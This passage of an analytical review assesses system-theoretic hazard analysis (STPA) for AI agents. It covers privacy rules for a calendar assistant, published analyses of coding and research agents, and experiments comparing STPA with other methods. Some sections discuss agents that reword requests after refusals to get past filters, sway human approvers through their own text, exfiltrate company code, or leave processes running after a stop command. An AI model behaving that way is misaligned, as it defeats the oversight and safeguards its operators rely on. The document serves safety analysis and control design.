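The authors turn each requirement into a rule that software can check. The requirement about notice becomes a rule about the order of tool calls: after each "update event", the assistant must send one email to every attendee. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data. Let *R*(*d*) be the set of people who may see a piece of information *d*. The rule then has two parts:

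- The assistant may send a message *m* to a person *p* only if *p* ∈ *R*(*m*).
- If the assistant derives *m* from *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ, then *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*dₖ*).

The second part prevents the assistant from getting around the rule by paraphrasing, since a summary of a private event is as private as the event. It is also very strict. In the medical appointment example, only the user may see the appointment. The assistant moves a noon meeting with Bob to three o'clock and chooses that time because of the appointment, so on a literal reading only the user may see the new time. The notice rule requires the assistant to email Bob, but the privacy rule forbids telling him when to come. The paper allows the user to resolve such a case by confirming what is private, but this adds a decision for the user.

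To limit the number of such decisions, Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers.

| Tier | What the enforcing program does | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | Private data would go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a further call | Each attendee must get an email after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the call without asking | The first notice to each attendee after a change |
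| Confirmation | Asks the user | The email might need to include private information |

The program needs labels to apply these rules. Doshi and colleagues propose adding them to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The labels would record a tool's capability, such as reading or writing, the confidentiality of data, and whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted. The program could then keep private data from any tool that writes to the outside, including newly added tools. If a label is "unsure", the program could ask the user. This depends on tools being labeled honestly, and Doshi and colleagues concede that an open market of tools would need further ways to establish trust in the labels.

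They tested the proposal only on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The Alloy software searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data, and with them it found none. The rules still allowed useful sequences, such as rescheduling an event and emailing the participants. The result shows that the rules are consistent and work on the modelled tools if every label is correct. They did not test the rules with a running language model or real users, and they left the program that would enforce the rules, trials on real workflows and measurements of lost usefulness to future work.

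### What a boundary can enforce without understanding the task

The calendar assistant has one job. The office agent's constraints vary much more in what a program would have to know to enforce them.

| Constraint | What the program must know | Useful work at risk |
|---|---|---|
| No email goes to outside addresses | The address | Messages to customers, auditors and contractors |
| No confidential file goes to a person without permission | The file's label and the access list | Summaries that draw on confidential files but reveal nothing |
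| No deletion happens without a backup | Whether a backup exists | Erasure that the law requires |
| Every attendee hears about a moved meeting | The attendee list and the log of calls | Very little |
| Figures in an email are current and approved | What the figures mean and which version the finance department approved | All figures that nobody has registered as approved |
| Every action belongs to the task | What the employee meant | Most of the agent's initiative |

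A program can enforce the first four rules using records the company already keeps, because these rules concern where information goes, whether somebody can undo an action, and whether one action follows another. The last two depend on meaning. The company could turn the fifth into a lookup by keeping a register of approved figures and allowing the agent to send only those. For the sixth, it could restrict the agent to a fixed menu of tasks, but then the agent would no longer be open-ended.

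So the boundary protects well against leaks (H-1) and lost records (H-3), but much less against wrong information (H-2). It gives almost no protection against the bad advice about cleaning products, because that answer is text from the agent to the employee who asked, and the agent can hardly do its work without sending such text.

Even when the boundary protects information well, it can block harmless messages. Suppose the office agent reads the payroll file, which only the employee and the head of personnel may see, and then the invitation to the budget meeting, which the attendees may see. If the head of personnel is not attending, the employee is the only person who may see both. A strict program would stop the agent from telling the other attendees even the time of the meeting, because everything the agent has read could have influenced what it writes. Doshi and colleagues discuss ways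 to reduce this problem, such as hiding data from the model until it is needed or tracking which data influenced a message. The first requires somebody to decide what the agent needs, and the second is hard to do reliably inside a language model.

The employee can approve exceptions, but people who see too many approval requests start accepting them out of habit. Doshi and colleagues cite this problem, and accept "reduced autonomy and utility" in exchange for guarantees. They also think that some high-stakes settings should have no agent. Their position is defensible, but they answer the objection partly by making the agent less open-ended.

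### Agents that adapt to their safeguards

All of these safeguards face a further problem if the agent's behaviour changes in response to them, which can happen even without any intent on its part. An agent whose request is refused may try another wording or another tool, and training that rewards finished tasks will reinforce whatever gets past the checks.

STPA might seem to cover this already, since its definition of a hazard assumes worst-case conditions in the surroundings, so the analyst does not have to estimate how likely they are. The analyst can treat the agent the same way and assume that it will issue the most harmful command available at every step. A safeguard that holds for every possible sequence of tool calls also holds for the sequence an adaptive agent chooses, whatever its reasons. The Alloy search works this way, but only for sequences up to a fixed length.

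The opposing argument is that "worst-case" describes the system's environment, but the agent is a controller inside the system. An analyst can record the agent's behaviour as an inadequate control algorithm, but that category does not prompt the analyst to ask how the agent will respond to the safeguard. The analyst also has to specify the worst case, and may think of bad weather or a malicious email but not of an agent that rewrites its request after each refusal.

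The difference is large for safeguards that work only most of the time. If a filter catches 99 of every 100 forbidden emails, a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An agent that learns from each refusal could raise that chance further. An analyst who treated the filter's misses as occasional faults would badly underestimate the risk.

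The worst-case assumption works for a mail server that checks every address against a list, as long as the agent cannot edit the list. It provides much less assurance when the safeguard is another model's judgement or an employee's approval, because the agent can influence both through the text it writes. Engineers can reduce that influence by building the approval request from the tool call, so the employee sees the recipient, the file and its labels instead of the agent's description of them.

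## Published analyses of AI agents and how large they became

Only a handful of teams have published a worked STPA of an AI system, and the first systems they analyzed were not agents. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) studied three stages of text-to-image models, which were data processing, combining the model with others, and use. They applied both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, an older technique that lists the ways each part of a system can fail. The analysis uncovered social and ethical risks, although neither technique was designed for that purpose.

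The three systems in *From Silos to Systems* were a sepsis alarm for premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image models that artists use for storyboards. The lead author had access to developers through monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin program, and through eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image models. The work produced nine control diagrams, three for each system.

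The analyses of the three systems identified 14 losses in all, including a patient's death for the insulin program and a loss of creativity and diversity for storyboards. Engineers agree that an aircraft crash is a loss, but people dispute which effects of an AI system count as harm. The paper therefore recommends taking losses from published lists of harms, regulations and work with the affected communities.

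In the diagrams for the image models, an artist's prompts are a control action. Because a prompt can be any text, one arrow represents an unlimited number of commands. Later analyses of agents use the same shortcut. A revised version of the paper is more cautious than the original and says STPA's steps need "targeted adaptations" for AI.

### Three agents, and how much of each the analysts covered

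Three analyses from 2025 and 2026 deal with agents.

| Analysis | Agent | Source of the description | Size of the model | What the analysts worked through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius | Research assistant inside an AI company | A published sketch of a safety argument | 14 entities, 6 losses, 18 hazards | 1 loss, 1 hazard, 4 unsafe control actions with one scenario each |
| *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* | Chat monitor at an intelligence agency | An invented case | 1 loss, 1 hazard | 4 unsafe control actions, 13 scenarios |
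| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agent inside an AI company | Public documents and laws | 3 controllers, 7 control actions, 6 losses, 8 hazards | 22 unsafe control actions, about 250 scenarios |

The agent that Mylius analysed runs experiments for a developer, reads and writes code in the company's file store, and uses a web browser. The description comes from Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The 14 entities include the agent, the developer, two models that monitor the agent, a human auditor and the program that passes messages between them.

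Mylius meant the analysis as a demonstration and narrowed it at every step. He assumed that threat modelling had already produced the 18 hazards, so STPA did not find them. He prints four of the hazards and follows one, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. His control actions are numbered up to 24. He gives a table of unsafe control actions for four of them and explains four entries from the table, without claiming that these matter more than the rest.

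Carlucci and colleagues kept their analysis small by staying at a high level. Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers, with the company's code as the main controlled process. They say a full model would have to split monitoring, code review, access control and incident response into many parts and would be too dense for an exploratory paper.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses its worked example to try out a table of prompts for the third and fourth steps of STPA. Each row links a placeholder hazard ("System safety constraint X not met") to a property of AI that could cause it, such as people's dependence on the system or changes to the system after updates. The table covers only people controlling a system that contains an AI. It leaves out groups of agents, systems that modify themselves,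 and the managers and regulators above the people in charge.

The example agent reads suspects' chats and flags plans for a bombing. It can use the internet, news feeds and other intelligence data. The analysis identifies four unsafe control actions, all by the people who oversee the agent: failing to withdraw a poor agent, updating it needlessly, acting too late, and putting it back into service because they wrongly believe it is safe. The analysis does not list the agent's own commands. STPA permits this, since an analyst can treat the agent as the process under control and consider its behaviour in the fourth step. As a result, the third step did not have to cover everything an agent with internet access can do.

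The analysis lists only one loss, a bomb going off in a crowded place, yet one row of the scenario table adds people affected by false alarms. Whoever filled in the fourth step evidently noticed a harm that the first step had left out. Analysts using STPA are supposed to move back and forth between steps, but here nobody went back to add the loss and look for its hazards.

### A shutdown that comes too late

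The most useful result in Mylius is a scenario that concerns the company rather than the model. The developers who maintain the safeguards discover that the agent has tried to send company code outside. They can shut it down, but they delay because the company wants a high-priority research task finished, and they tell themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff object but lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent keeps running and the company loses the code.

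In this scenario, the detection and the shutdown command both work. Testing the model or the monitor would reveal no fault, because the problem is that the research managers can overrule the security staff. A remedy would be to let the security staff stop the agent without the managers' consent.

Carlucci and colleagues reached a similar result. One unsafe control action they identify is the safety team stopping the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The causes they list for late or missing stop commands include slow internal procedures, late alerts, and the personal or organisational downsides of acting. In public accounts of monitoring that give a figure, a person reviews an agent's session about 30 minutes after it ends. By then, automated systems may already have picked up the agent's code and used it elsewhere.

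From this, Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement that detection and intervention must be faster than the agent for any action that affects safety. Otherwise, the company must slow the agent down or hold its output until the reviewers catch up. An engineer could build the queue for holding output without knowing what the agent will do next. The paper has three such constraints for each of its eight hazards: one to prevent the hazard, one to detect and correct it, and one to recover after a loss.

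The two analyses agree, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that STPA leads different people to the same findings. Carlucci and colleagues knew the earlier work and thank Mylius for comments. Fillingham also co-wrote the chat-monitoring analysis, whose acknowledgments include Mylius. The idea that commercial pressure delays a shutdown would also occur to many people who have worked in a company. Mylius concedes that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He compares his findings with the safety case he started from, which was not meant to be exhaustive, so a gap in it is little evidence of what a thorough analyst would miss without STPA.

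### One row for every shell command

The table by Carlucci and colleagues lists seven control actions, five of which belong to people. The engineer can stop the agent, instruct it in a chat window or change its permissions. The safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with a more trusted model's. The agent can write code and execute shell commands.

The row for shell commands lists two unsafe cases: the agent doesn't execute commands that its task requires, or it executes commands that "exceed scope of assigned task". The cells for wrong timing and wrong duration are empty.

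Suppose an engineer asks the agent to free some space on a server, and the agent deletes old activity logs that investigators needed to trace a break-in. The command was clearly within scope but did harm, so neither entry covers it. The agent might also compress a folder to save space and delete the original before checking that the compressed copy opens. The row has no entry for errors of order like this one. Or the agent might start a clean-up program that keeps deleting files for months. That would belong in the duration column, which Carlucci and colleagues left empty for all seven control actions.

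The entry about scope has the same problem as the office agent's "assigned task". So does the matching safety constraint, which limits the agent's permissions to the minimum the current task requires. Someone still has to decide whether "free some space" covers another team's test data.

The fourth step adds little about the shell. The final table links three scenario types to the shell row, including one in which the agent misreads what the task covers, and eleven to the safety team's failure to stop an agent whose output is harmful. The agent's two control actions account for 6 of the 22 unsafe control actions and 16 of the 93 links between scenario types and unsafe control actions.

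Carlucci and colleagues had good reason to concentrate on people, because they were studying whether people can keep control of the agent. A top-down analysis should also begin with broad entries. The next step would be to split shell commands by their effects, such as deleting data, using the network or starting other programs, and ask the four questions about each group. An analyst could do that in a few days, but nobody has published the result. The existing analysis therefore shows that the shell fits into a table as one row, but not how well that row can be refined.

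One scenario type counts in favour of STPA. In it, programs that the agent started keep running after somebody stops the agent. The control diagram does not represent such programs, but asking why a stop command might not work still led to them. So the fourth step can sometimes find a route that is missing from the diagram. However, a language model proposed the candidate scenarios, and any description of how computers run programs would include this one, so STPA may not be the reason it was found.

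### Control actions with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues also applied a related method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis. Engineers use STECA when a system exists only as a description of how it should work. They identify each controller in the description, with its commands and feedback, and record whatever is missing.

AI companies do not publish a description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company. They used the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and legislation in California and the European Union. They labelled each element as explicit, implied or absent. Where a source did not specify who was responsible for something, they left the gap and counted it as a finding.

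The resulting model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, with about 50 points where the description is incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agent may use
- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting the model, or moving its work elsewhere, when confidence in it drops
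- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, but Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record names nobody responsible for them. They do not claim that the companies have nobody in these roles, and they treat each gap in the record as something the companies should disclose.

The public documents describe four mechanisms that restrict the coding agent: access controls, a list of permitted commands, automated tests of code changes, and a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. The documents do not say who writes the rules that each mechanism enforces. This gap matters for the idea of controlling an agent at the boundary of the system. For example, if the office agent's mail server blocks confidential files according to a list, and nobody is responsible for updating that list, the server will let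 new confidential files through.

Another of their findings is less convincing. They report that the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model, by allowing it inside the company before a full audit, but no one who can reduce it. The contrast is less sharp than they claim, because their own table gives the same safety officer the authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. They may mean that no one has explicit authority to withdraw a model already in use, which would fit with the pause having no owner.

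A STECA analysis grows slowly because it produces only two or three points for each control relationship. In the same paper, STPA produced about 36 scenarios for each control action. The size of a STECA analysis also does not depend on how many commands the agent can give. If a company gave its agent a hundred new tools, the analysis would still contain only one question about who maintains the access policy. However, STECA cannot show which of those tools are dangerous.

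### From seven control actions to twenty-four

Carlucci and colleagues provide the only published figures for estimating how an STPA of an agent grows. Their analysis has 7 control actions, 22 unsafe control actions (about 3.1 per control action), and about 250 loss scenarios (about 11.4 per unsafe control action). For each unsafe control action, that averages nearly three scenarios in each of Thomas's four classes, whereas a minimal analysis would have one in each.

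For an illustration, take 24 control actions, the number that the numbering in Mylius reaches:

24 × (22 ÷ 7) ≈ 75 unsafe control actions

24 × (250 ÷ 7) ≈ 860 loss scenarios

If each scenario took fifteen minutes, the 860 scenarios would take one person 215 hours, or between five and six working weeks. Splitting the shell into ten kinds of command would bring the total to 33 control actions, about 104 unsafe ones and nearly 1,200 scenarios. These numbers are large but ordinary for a company that builds such agents. They are also far below the tens of thousands of cells in a full set of context tables, because the analysts wrote down the contexts that occurred to them and did not go through every combination.

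The projection is based on a single analysis with broad control actions, and it assumes that the ratios stay the same. They could rise with more controllers, since each controller's mistakes can depend on what the others do. The projection also leaves out harmful sequences of individually harmless commands. For an agent with a shell, the real total could therefore be much higher, and the figure of 860 does not measure how many hazards the analysts would still have missed.

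The authors already found 250 scenarios "far too granular" for such a simple control structure and hard to characterise, so they had a language model group them into types. They describe the result as approximately 30 types, though the table lists 35. At the table's ratio, 860 scenarios would give about 120 types, but the real number would probably be lower because many types would recur.

Grouping scenarios into types makes the list readable but removes detail that engineers need. One type, "Stale or Cached Feedback", means that a controller acts on information that is no longer correct, which could happen in nearly any system. To write a requirement, an engineer has to know which information went out of date, how old it may be, and which decision depends on it. For example, an engineer can build and test "the permissions page must show changes within five seconds", but that requirement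 comes from a particular scenario, not from the type.

The loss of detail also matters for safety cases, which Mylius proposes building directly from an STPA. The main claim, that the system is safe to use in a given setting, rests on claims that each loss will not happen. Those rest on claims about hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and each scenario needs evidence that a safeguard deals with it. With 860 scenarios, a company would need this evidence 860 times. With 35 types it would need far less, but a claim such as "nobody acts on outdated information" is so broad that evidence could hardly establish it.

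### Cost, expertise and judgement

Mylius answers several objections an AI company might raise, including the complaint that STPA is slow and bureaucratic. He replies that a company can limit the analysis to the losses it cares about most. The analysts still need a detailed control structure, but in the third step they can drop every unsafe control action that does not lead to one of those losses. His own analysis does this and shows how much work it saves. The company must know its worst losses in advance, however, which is easier for an agent that handles secret code than for one that answers any question an employee asks.

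Mylius argues that the effort spent on an analysis should match the severity of the possible harm, and that defects are more expensive to fix later in development. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial was about keeping Google's services running, so it is only indirect evidence for agents. He also expects companies to reuse much of an analysis for other products and threats. This seems right for the parts about people and procedures, such as who may order a shutdown, but is less clear for the agent's own actions, which change with every new tool.

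Some companies may lack people who know STPA. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn it in a few weeks, and that outside experts and training courses can help. He recommends that one or two such people do the analysis and get the technical details from colleagues who know the agent well. The plan is reasonable, but the published analyses suggest that applying the definitions takes practice. One of his four unsafe control actions is a command to clear the agent's memory that has no effect because of a software bug. He lists it under "not provided", but by the handbook's definitions the controller gave the command and the process failed to carry it out, so it belongs in the fourth step.

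The table by Carlucci and colleagues has a similar problem. It lists stopping an agent that is working normally as unsafe and links this to two hazards: that the safeguards do not match the agent's abilities, and that the agent has a task the company has not validated it for. It is hard to see how stopping a healthy agent would cause either. The more obvious harm is lost or half-finished work, which no hazard on the list covers. Such errors do not undermine the main findings, but they make the analysis harder to maintain, because an engineer who follows the links to see what a change affects will be led to the wrong parts of it.

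Mylius responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that AI companies have little data on rare and severe events, so expert judgement may be more suitable than numbers. This is a good reply to someone who wants probabilities, but it does not address the concern that two analysts would produce different lists.

Mylius's analysis can be roughly compared with that of Carlucci and colleagues because both concern an agent that writes code inside an AI company. Each lists six losses, and four are much the same: intellectual property, reputation, money and legal standing. Mylius adds lost productivity and damage to operations, while Carlucci and colleagues add breaches of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, and people's loss of control over the company's systems. The hazards differ more. Mylius has 18, and the ones he prints are things the agent does, such as sending out sensitive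 data. Carlucci and colleagues have eight, most of them conditions of the system, such as an agent with more permissions than its task requires. Describing hazards as conditions is closer to the handbook's definition of a hazard as a system state. It also leads to different safeguards, because a company can remove a permission before the agent acts.

The two teams had different purposes and started from different documents, so their analyses were bound to differ somewhat. No one has yet given two teams the same description of an agent and compared their results.

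The last objection is that a company's existing methods may be good enough. Mylius replies that without a systematic method, nobody can verify that the analysis is complete. But STPA cannot guarantee completeness either, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* says of all hazard analysis techniques. Mylius's stronger argument is that the links between losses and scenarios should make updates easier, as Leveson and Thomas also expect. This holds as long as the links are right.

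### No check against a running agent

Carlucci and colleagues had feared that public documents would not contain enough information, but this was less of a problem than they expected. They could use the documents to construct a plausible control structure and find hazards in it, but not to show that any company has those hazards, which they say was outside their scope to confirm. They also decline to rank the hazards, because that would require data on how often things go wrong and how badly, so the paper's 22 unsafe control actions are in no order of importance.

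Mylius worked from a sketch of a safety case, and the third analysis uses an invented intelligence agency. *From Silos to Systems* comes closest to checking its results, though it covers narrower systems. Its lead author compared the results with earlier research and specialists' views. Specialists can judge whether a hazard is believable, but they may miss the same hazards as the analyst.

None of the three analyses of agents reports how many hours it took. Mylius recommends a trial that would fill this gap, in which a company would analyse one threat to a real system with help from its developers, record the cost, and count the serious scenarios that the company's current methods had missed.

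A company could test some of the findings even sooner. For example, according to both analyses of agents in AI companies, stop commands will come too late. A company can check this prediction with data it already has if it logs when its monitors raise an alarm and when somebody stops the agent.

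## Experiments that compare the method with others

Much of the case for STPA rests on the handbook's claim that the method has always found everything the older methods found, and more. But the comparisons vary a lot in quality, and many were run by people who develop or teach STPA.

### Twenty-one students and three controllers

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing STPA with these techniques. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart with some experience in embedded software. Only five had a background in safety analysis, three in fault trees and two in FMEA.

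The experimenters assigned the students at random to three groups of seven. Each group received a one-hour lecture on safety engineering and two hours of training in each technique. The systems, listed from least to most complex, were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Every group used each technique once and saw each system once, so a strong group could not give one technique an advantage. For example, one group applied STPA to the doors, FMEA to the brakes and fault trees to collision avoidance. Each session lasted at most two hours and ended with a common list of requirements that the software must meet to be safe.

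| Mean over the three systems | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found ("recall") | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of requirement types found ("coverage") | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Time needed | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than fault trees (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021), and both differences were statistically significant. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the techniques were equally good. STPA also took significantly longer. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use. They rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003), although the abstract reports no significant difference in applicability.

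The paper measures efficiency by time alone and so ranks STPA last. Dividing each method's share of requirements by the minutes it took puts STPA first, at 0.38 percentage points per minute, followed by FMEA at 0.35 and fault trees at 0.26. The STPA groups used nearly all of their 120 minutes and may have run out of time, while the fault-tree groups stopped with about half an hour left. Without the limit, STPA might have taken longer and had a larger lead in the share of requirements.

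The students did not know the hypotheses, which is a useful safeguard, but the experimenters were less neutral. One of the three people in their pilot study was developing software to support STPA, and the 2024 *Book of abstracts and presentations* of the European STAMP workshop lists Wagner and Thomas on the workshop's scientific committee. The coverage score may also favour STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types using a scheme based partly on Leveson's own list of control flaws.

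### A recall score that adds up to 100 per cent

Recall normally means the share of the real items that a search finds. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no list of all the real requirements, so they divided the number each technique produced by the total from all three.

The three mean scores add up to exactly 100 per cent, probably because the total counted a requirement again each time another group reported it. If so, each score is a share of everything the groups wrote down, and three groups with the same perfect list would each have scored 33 per cent. The scores would also add up to 100 per cent if no two techniques ever led to the same requirement. That is hard to believe for a train door, since any group should write down that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. It would also contradict the handbook, because STPA would have missed everything the other two techniques found.

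The published means, medians and standard deviations are enough to work out each system's scores. They fit shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent for STPA, FMEA and fault trees on one system, 45, 36 and 18 on another, and 47, 32 and 21 on the third. These shares correspond to ratios of 4:3:3, 5:4:2 and 9:6:4, so the groups may have found exactly these numbers of requirements, or multiples of them. If they found exactly these numbers, STPA produced only one more requirement than FMEA on two of the three systems.

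STPA led on all three systems, which is a point in its favour. The p-values are less trustworthy because each technique has only three group results, and the significance test assumes the results are independent, which shares that must add up to 100 per cent cannot be. The result is decent evidence that beginners write down more requirements with STPA than with the other two techniques, but weak evidence about how many requirements they miss.

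### How far analysts agree

A long list is less useful if the same analyst would write a different one next month. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested this for STPA and two other methods for analysing systems of people and technology, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured how closely participants' second analyses matched their first, and how closely the analyses matched an expert standard.

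They used signal detection theory, which counts false alarms as well as hits. A companion paper on one of the rival methods, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, combines the counts into the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of real risks the analyst named, and FN is the number missed. FP is the number of false alarms, and TN is the number of false candidates the analyst rightly left out. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what guessing would produce, and −1 means complete disagreement.

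Suppose there are 20 candidate risks for the office agent, and experts consider ten of them real. One analyst names eight risks, six of them real. That gives 6 hits, 2 false alarms, 4 misses and 8 correct omissions, for a score of 40 ÷ √9,600, or about 0.41. A second analyst names sixteen risks, nine of them real, and scores 20 ÷ √6,400 = 0.25. The second analyst would score higher if only hits counted, but anyone using that list would spend much of their time on its seven false alarms. Researchers can also use the formula to measure how stable an analyst is, by comparing a later list with the analyst's first list instead of the experts' list.

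STPA identified the most risks of the three methods compared in the study by Hulme and colleagues. All three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. Two of the researchers, Stanton and Salmon, had a stake in the result because they had helped develop the other two methods. But those methods did no better on reliability and validity, so bias against STPA is unlikely to explain its scores.

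*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, examined how much different analysts agree when they use CAST, an accident investigation method based on the same accident model as STPA. With 30 experts and 360 comparisons, the study found weak to moderate agreement, though it was higher than for the two rival methods. STPA analysts may well agree less, because they have to imagine what might happen rather than explain something that already has.

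STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, in which McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods against a benchmark analysis of an invented workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient. But a different analyst applied each method, so the result may only mean that the STPA analyst was the best of the four.

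Working in teams should make the analysis more valid. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found high validity for Net-HARMS when they pooled the participants' analyses. In the example above, if two analysts like the first one work independently and combine their lists, they can expect to find 84 per cent of the real risks instead of 60, but also to accept 36 per cent of the false ones instead of 20. The score rises from 0.41 to about 0.49, and a third analyst adds almost nothing because the false alarms keep accumulating.

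Weak agreement is a particular problem for a system that changes often. Suppose the office agent gets its thirteenth tool, an analyst repeats the analysis, and the new list has ten more hazards. Some may come from the tool and others from the analyst making different judgments this time. Engineers can limit this variation by keeping the old analysis and changing only the entries that the new tool affects, but then they also keep its omissions.

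### Regulators and the double engine shutdown

Aviation allows STPA to be tested against problems that occurred in service, rather than against an expert's list. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report on a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) project. About 20 specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to systems that regulators had already approved on the basis of standard methods. They saw what had gone wrong with these systems in operation only after they had done the analysis.

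In *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, vanHoudt and Thomas (2025) illustrate the specialists' method with a system that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust after the crew has commanded low thrust. The shutdown can keep an aircraft from running off the runway, but it is dangerous in flight. They asked why the controller would command a shutdown in the air, and answered that it might have wrongly registered the aircraft as on the ground and the engine as stuck. In one of the flaws they describe, nothing fails, but three systems interact so that both engines shut down if the crew moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

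Aircraft with this kind of protection had lost both engines in 2016 and 2018. In the 2018 event, the aircraft landed, but the crew could not restart the engines, and maintenance staff found no broken component. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the design flaws in both events exactly matched those that STPA had identified.

An earlier analysis makes this more persuasive. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a 2014 study at Rolls-Royce that applied STPA to a similar engine control system after two years of flight testing. It found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. Because the analysts could not have known about events that happened two and four years later on other aircraft, their study is much better evidence than a longer list of hazards.

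It is still not a controlled comparison. STPA began after the standard process had finished, and a fresh team might have found some of the flaws with any method. Nobody gave a second team the old methods and the same amount of time. The organisers of the FAA project could also choose a system that they knew had failed. A fair test would include accidents that an earlier STPA did not predict, and systems that went on to work without trouble, to see how many alarming scenarios STPA produces for those systems.

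The project's formal findings come from a survey, and the percentages in vanHoudt and Thomas are consistent with 16 respondents. All of them agreed that STPA provides a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about software. Sixty-nine per cent said it would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 6 per cent said it would not, and 25 per cent gave no answer. The project had included discussions of the 737 MAX accidents and their relationship to STPA, so the respondents were judging with hindsight.

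Both authors had a stake, since Thomas co-wrote the handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. Thomas also has an online STPA school, whose *Evaluation comments from professionals* include a survey taken after a class for staff of the US nuclear regulator, who agreed unanimously that STPA gives new insights beyond their current processes. Participants in the aviation survey answered nearly the same question, which makes that survey look rather like course feedback. Their answers may still be sincere, but people who have just spent days learning a method are poorly placed to compare it with alternatives.

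Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the project was limited in scope and did not cover a full certification. They also say that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator, that becoming one usually takes years of practice on large projects, and that without one "success is limited". This may well be true, but it lets defenders of STPA blame any poor result on badly trained analysts. It is also in some tension with Mylius's estimate that a system-safety specialist could learn STPA in a few weeks, and with the results the Stuttgart students got after two hours of training.

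### Measuring completeness without the full list

An appendix to the same FAA report summarises dozens of other uses of STPA in aviation. In a 2017 comparison by MIT and the US Air Force, separate expert teams applied STPA and functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method, to an unmanned aircraft with automatic collision avoidance. The standard method did not cover five of the nine categories of unsafe coordination, which contained about 45 per cent of the known scenarios. In the other four categories, it missed 55 per cent of the scenarios that STPA identified. Overall, it missed about three-quarters of the scenarios (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75).

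The figure is less decisive than it sounds because it is measured against STPA's own findings. STPA therefore scores 100 per cent automatically, and a hazard that only the other team found would not count. The comparison shows that the standard method missed much of what STPA found, but it cannot identify hazards that STPA missed.

Counts also depend on how finely analysts divide their findings. For example, when Carlucci and colleagues grouped their scenarios into types, the list became much shorter but covered the same hazards. A method with a separate entry for each kind of bad timing will produce a longer list than one with a single entry for "wrong timing".

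Two independent hazard lists can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams' findings are independent. Two STPA teams with the same diagram would probably miss the same hazards, so their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. Comparing an STPA team with one that used a different method would be less prone to this error. The Stuttgart experiment had a suitable design, but the paper does not report how many requirements the lists shared.

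Real incidents provide a better check. In a 2020 comparison by Thomas, which Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise, professional teams applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system with automatic controls and human operators. The system had suffered serious incidents that none of the teams knew about, and only the STPA team identified the design flaws responsible. Because the teams worked independently, STPA did not have the advantage of a second look at the system. However, the comparison covers only one system, and Thomas is again the author.

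### Carrying the results over to an agent

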